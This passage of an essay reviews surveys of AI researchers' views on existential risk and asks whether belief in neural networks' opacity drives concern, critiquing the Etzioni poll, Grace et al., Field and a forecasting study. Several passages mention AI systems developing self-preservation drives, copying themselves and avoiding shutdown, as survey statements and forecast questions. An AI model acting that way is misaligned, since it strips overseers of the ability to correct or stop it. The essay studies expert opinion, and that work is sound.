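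Scott Alexander answered with a list of his own in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex. It names ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, as well as Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. The list is a good answer to the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but it can't show how common the concern was. It also includes people with quite different attitudes, such as the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass humans and welcomed the prospect.

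Alexander thought the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested and disagreed mainly about how soon to prepare. Both thought human-level AI was a long way off, neither wanted to ban research, and both were content for a few bright people to start on the problem. Even LeCun, perhaps the best-known sceptic, said people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions against it, however unlikely and distant it was.

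Opacity hardly came up. The people in these articles argued about how far off superintelligence was and whether an intelligent machine would have aims of its own. Lack of technical knowledge can't explain the disagreement, since Schmidhuber, LeCun and Bengio had all spent many years building neural networks. Schmidhuber thought Russell's concerns seemed reasonable, while a journalist could cite LeCun and Bengio as evidence that there was no need to panic.

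In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni presented the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

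In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so as no cause for concern. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was concerned. Dafoe and Russell added that an equally fair headline would have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15 per cent chance that the overall effect would be bad or extremely bad.

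Etzioni answered that scientists should assess claims about risk using data, and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, because a person can think a danger is 40 years away and still think it serious. Their own figure is weak evidence about the whole field, though, since only 29 of the most-cited authors replied.

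### Most researchers expected AI to stay opaque

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of its kind, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of them whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans could understand. Of the 912 who answered, only 20 per cent gave this better than even odds.

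Grace and colleagues introduced their question about unexplained AI reasoning by noting that people often consider it a risk factor. Most respondents expected AI reasoning to remain unexplained, but they thought disaster much less likely. When asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent or less. About 38 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more.

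These totals don't show whether the people who doubted AI's explanations were the same people who feared disaster. Imagine 100 researchers of whom 80 are doubtful about the explanations and 40 are concerned, meaning that they give disaster at least a 10 per cent chance. The totals would be the same in all three of these cases:

| | Concerned, among the 80 doubters | Concerned, among the other 20 |
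|---|---|---|
| Doubters are more concerned | 40 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| No relationship | 32 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| Doubters are less concerned | 20 (25%) | 20 (100%) |

In every row, at least half of the doubters aren't concerned. So for a large share of researchers, expecting opacity wasn't enough to make disaster seem even 10 per cent likely. We can't tell from the totals whether it made disaster seem any more likely.

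The individual answers could probably show whether people's views on explanations were related to their views on outcomes. All but 74 of the 2,778 people answered the question about good and bad outcomes, so at least 838 of the 912 who were asked about explanations must have answered both. Grace and colleagues discuss the two sets of answers separately. Anyone with the data could fill in the table above with the actual figures.

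The survey's result still depended on who replied and how they understood the questions. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, whose insect classifier had relied on bubbles, declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. This makes it hard to tell whether opacity affected the answers, since two researchers could both answer 5 per cent, one thinking of a network with hidden goals and the other of terrorists who use AI to design a virus. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey that asked whether researchers thought the risk was a concern.

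A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers a more open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the replies by hand, reports that 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 per cent misuse and 8.8 per cent misinformation. Only 3.8 per cent mentioned black boxes, 4.0 per cent the alignment and control of AI, and 3.4 per cent existential risk. Karanam concludes that extinction is a small part of what researchers worry about.

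That is true of their main worries, but a person can have more than one. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. People may also worry about opacity without naming it as their main worry. Hardly anyone did name it, although four in five of Grace's respondents didn't expect it to go away by 2028. Some researchers may worry about a consequence of opacity, such as biased decisions, and name that instead. Karanam could count one reply under several headings, but the published table doesn't show how many people mentioned both black boxes and extinction. About 1.4 per cent, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," said they weren't worried about anything.

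### Tools, agents and the off switch

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey, is the most direct attempt to find out which beliefs go with concern about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 per cent responded, and 111 people took part in all.

The statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts what they thought. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then turned the nine most common into statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the average ratings of three groups.

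| Statement | Agreed, all groups | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
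| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to think that humans could always turn them off and that others overstated the risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

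These are patterns across all the answers, and few respondents may have held either view in full. Since 43 per cent said that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77 per cent said that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have said both, if the same people answered both questions. It is sensible to hold both opinions, since someone might think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still guard against it.

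The numbers are also imprecise. Even a random sample of 111 people would give the 35 per cent figure for the off switch a margin of error of about 9 points. This sample wasn't random, because nine in ten of the people emailed didn't reply, and those already interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Their average ratings all match whole numbers divided by seven, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had strongly agreed about the off switch instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86.

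Field did not ask whether neural networks are opaque, and none of the nine statements mentions it, which suggests that few of the people Gates interviewed gave opacity as a reason to be calm. But Field was collecting objections, so anyone who thought opacity made AI more dangerous would have had no reason to mention it. Agreeing that AI will be a tool doesn't show what someone believes about opacity either, because they may think that its makers understand it, that nobody does, or that it doesn't matter. One respondent, asked about misconceptions, doubted that neural techniques could ever produce general AI, but thought that people might well use them where they don't belong, such as in control of a vehicle.

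Field found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Many respondents had never learned the vocabulary of AI safety, and only 21 per cent said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had "heard of" it, which is too low.) Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

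A few safety researchers could produce much of this pattern on their own. In an invented sample of 100 respondents, suppose ten are safety researchers who all know the term and all reject the off switch. Of the other 90, 15 know the term, and 40 per cent accept the off switch whether they know the term or not. Across the whole sample, 6 of the 25 people who know the term accept the off switch (24 per cent), compared with 30 of the 75 who don't know it (40 per cent). The gap is 16 points, even though knowing the term made no difference outside the safety group. The safety researchers might have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried enough to change careers.

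The results also give sceptics some support, because the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself, especially its harder topics. If people are complacent because they don't know safety research, others might be alarmed because they know less about machine learning, but neither gap shows who is right.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to finding causes. Each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, a famous warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People then rated the statements again. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish clearly from chance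 and was much the same whichever passage they had read. If scepticism came mainly from never having met the arguments, Russell's passage should have had a larger effect. But it took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could only have detected a fairly large effect.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people far more time with the arguments in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were experts.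 Over eight weeks both groups read, debated and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the worried participants hardly converged. The median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent at the start and 0.12 per cent at the end, while the median worried participant went from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. Some of those who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the debate: governments and the public had started to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't have been the main cause of the disagreement. The study had 22 hand-picked participants, so although it sheds light on how informed people disagree, it can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

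Rosenberg and colleagues list the questions that seemed to divide the two sides: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Opacity isn't on the list. It could lie behind the disagreement about goals, since people who could read a network's goals would have less to argue about, but the participants could also disagree about goals for other reasons. These disagreements reflected some very general differences in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

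The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their minds if they saw AI behave dangerously in the real world. As Amodei pointed out two years later, opacity makes it hard to catch a model planning something dangerous, so people who fear such plans have to rely on theory. If he is right, opacity may have kept sceptics calm by hiding the only kind of evidence that would have persuaded them. Even that evidence would have limited effect. The two sides found that few questions would do more to bring them together than whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair.

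### Which came first, the belief or the worry?

None of these studies reports whether people who think networks are opaque are more worried about AI than people who don't. Any such link could run in either direction, since people who already fear AI have a reason to notice and repeat every sign that nobody understands it, and those who find the fear ridiculous have a reason to answer that it's only software.

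Sergio, who called AI a tool, told Anthis and colleagues that at any word as alarming as "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Someone who stops listening at that point has rejected the conclusion before hearing anything about how networks work, and may well find the reasons later. Sergio was only one of 44 people, whom the researchers found through the attendance lists of online AI events and interviewed 57 times in total. The researchers say they didn't measure whether such ways of thinking affect how AI develops. The study does show that people can take opposite attitudes to the same way of building AI. Supporters of training it on huge amounts of data talked about rapid progress that could emerge without experts designing it in, while opponents associated the method with risks, from biased data to a possible threat to human existence.

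A whole profession could have a motive too. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* expresses surprise that AI researchers themselves had started to claim that superhuman AI is impossible. Researchers who felt their field was under attack might have found that claim attractive. They might instead have believed it all along, or concluded it from years of slow progress, and we can't tell which from the claim alone.

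Between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became famous, the date by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, stayed at 5 per cent. The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2022 survey was much smaller and drew on only two conferences, so the comparison isn't exact. But if such a large change in what researchers expected AI to do barely changed their concern, a change of mind about opacity might not have changed it much either.

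Some people did change their minds about the risk. Popular Science quoted Bengio in 2015 to calm its readers, but he later joined Geoffrey Hinton in arguing that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun still put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent in 2023. The three had written a review of deep learning together in 2015, and they can't have differed much in what they knew about how networks are built and trained. Yudkowsky, by contrast, stayed concerned about AI after he stopped doubting neural networks. He had long disliked their opacity, but it can't have been what first alarmed him, because he had expected the danger to come from some other design.

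To separate cause from effect, a researcher would have to change what people believe about opacity and see whether their concern changes too. The researcher could randomly assign half of a group of programmers to read how Nanda and colleagues worked out every step of a network that adds, and the other half to read how little of a large language model anyone can explain. Both halves would then answer questions about opacity and catastrophe. If 40 per cent of one half and 50 per cent of the other ended up seriously concerned, the researcher would need about 385 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 770 is roughly seven times the number who answered Field's survey. The researcher would also have to ask what each person had concluded from the reading, in case some became more worried and others less.

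Such an experiment would show how programmers react now. Nobody seems to have run one while people were arguing on SL4 or OSNews. Asking those people today why they were or weren't worried wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because they have since seen what neural networks can do.
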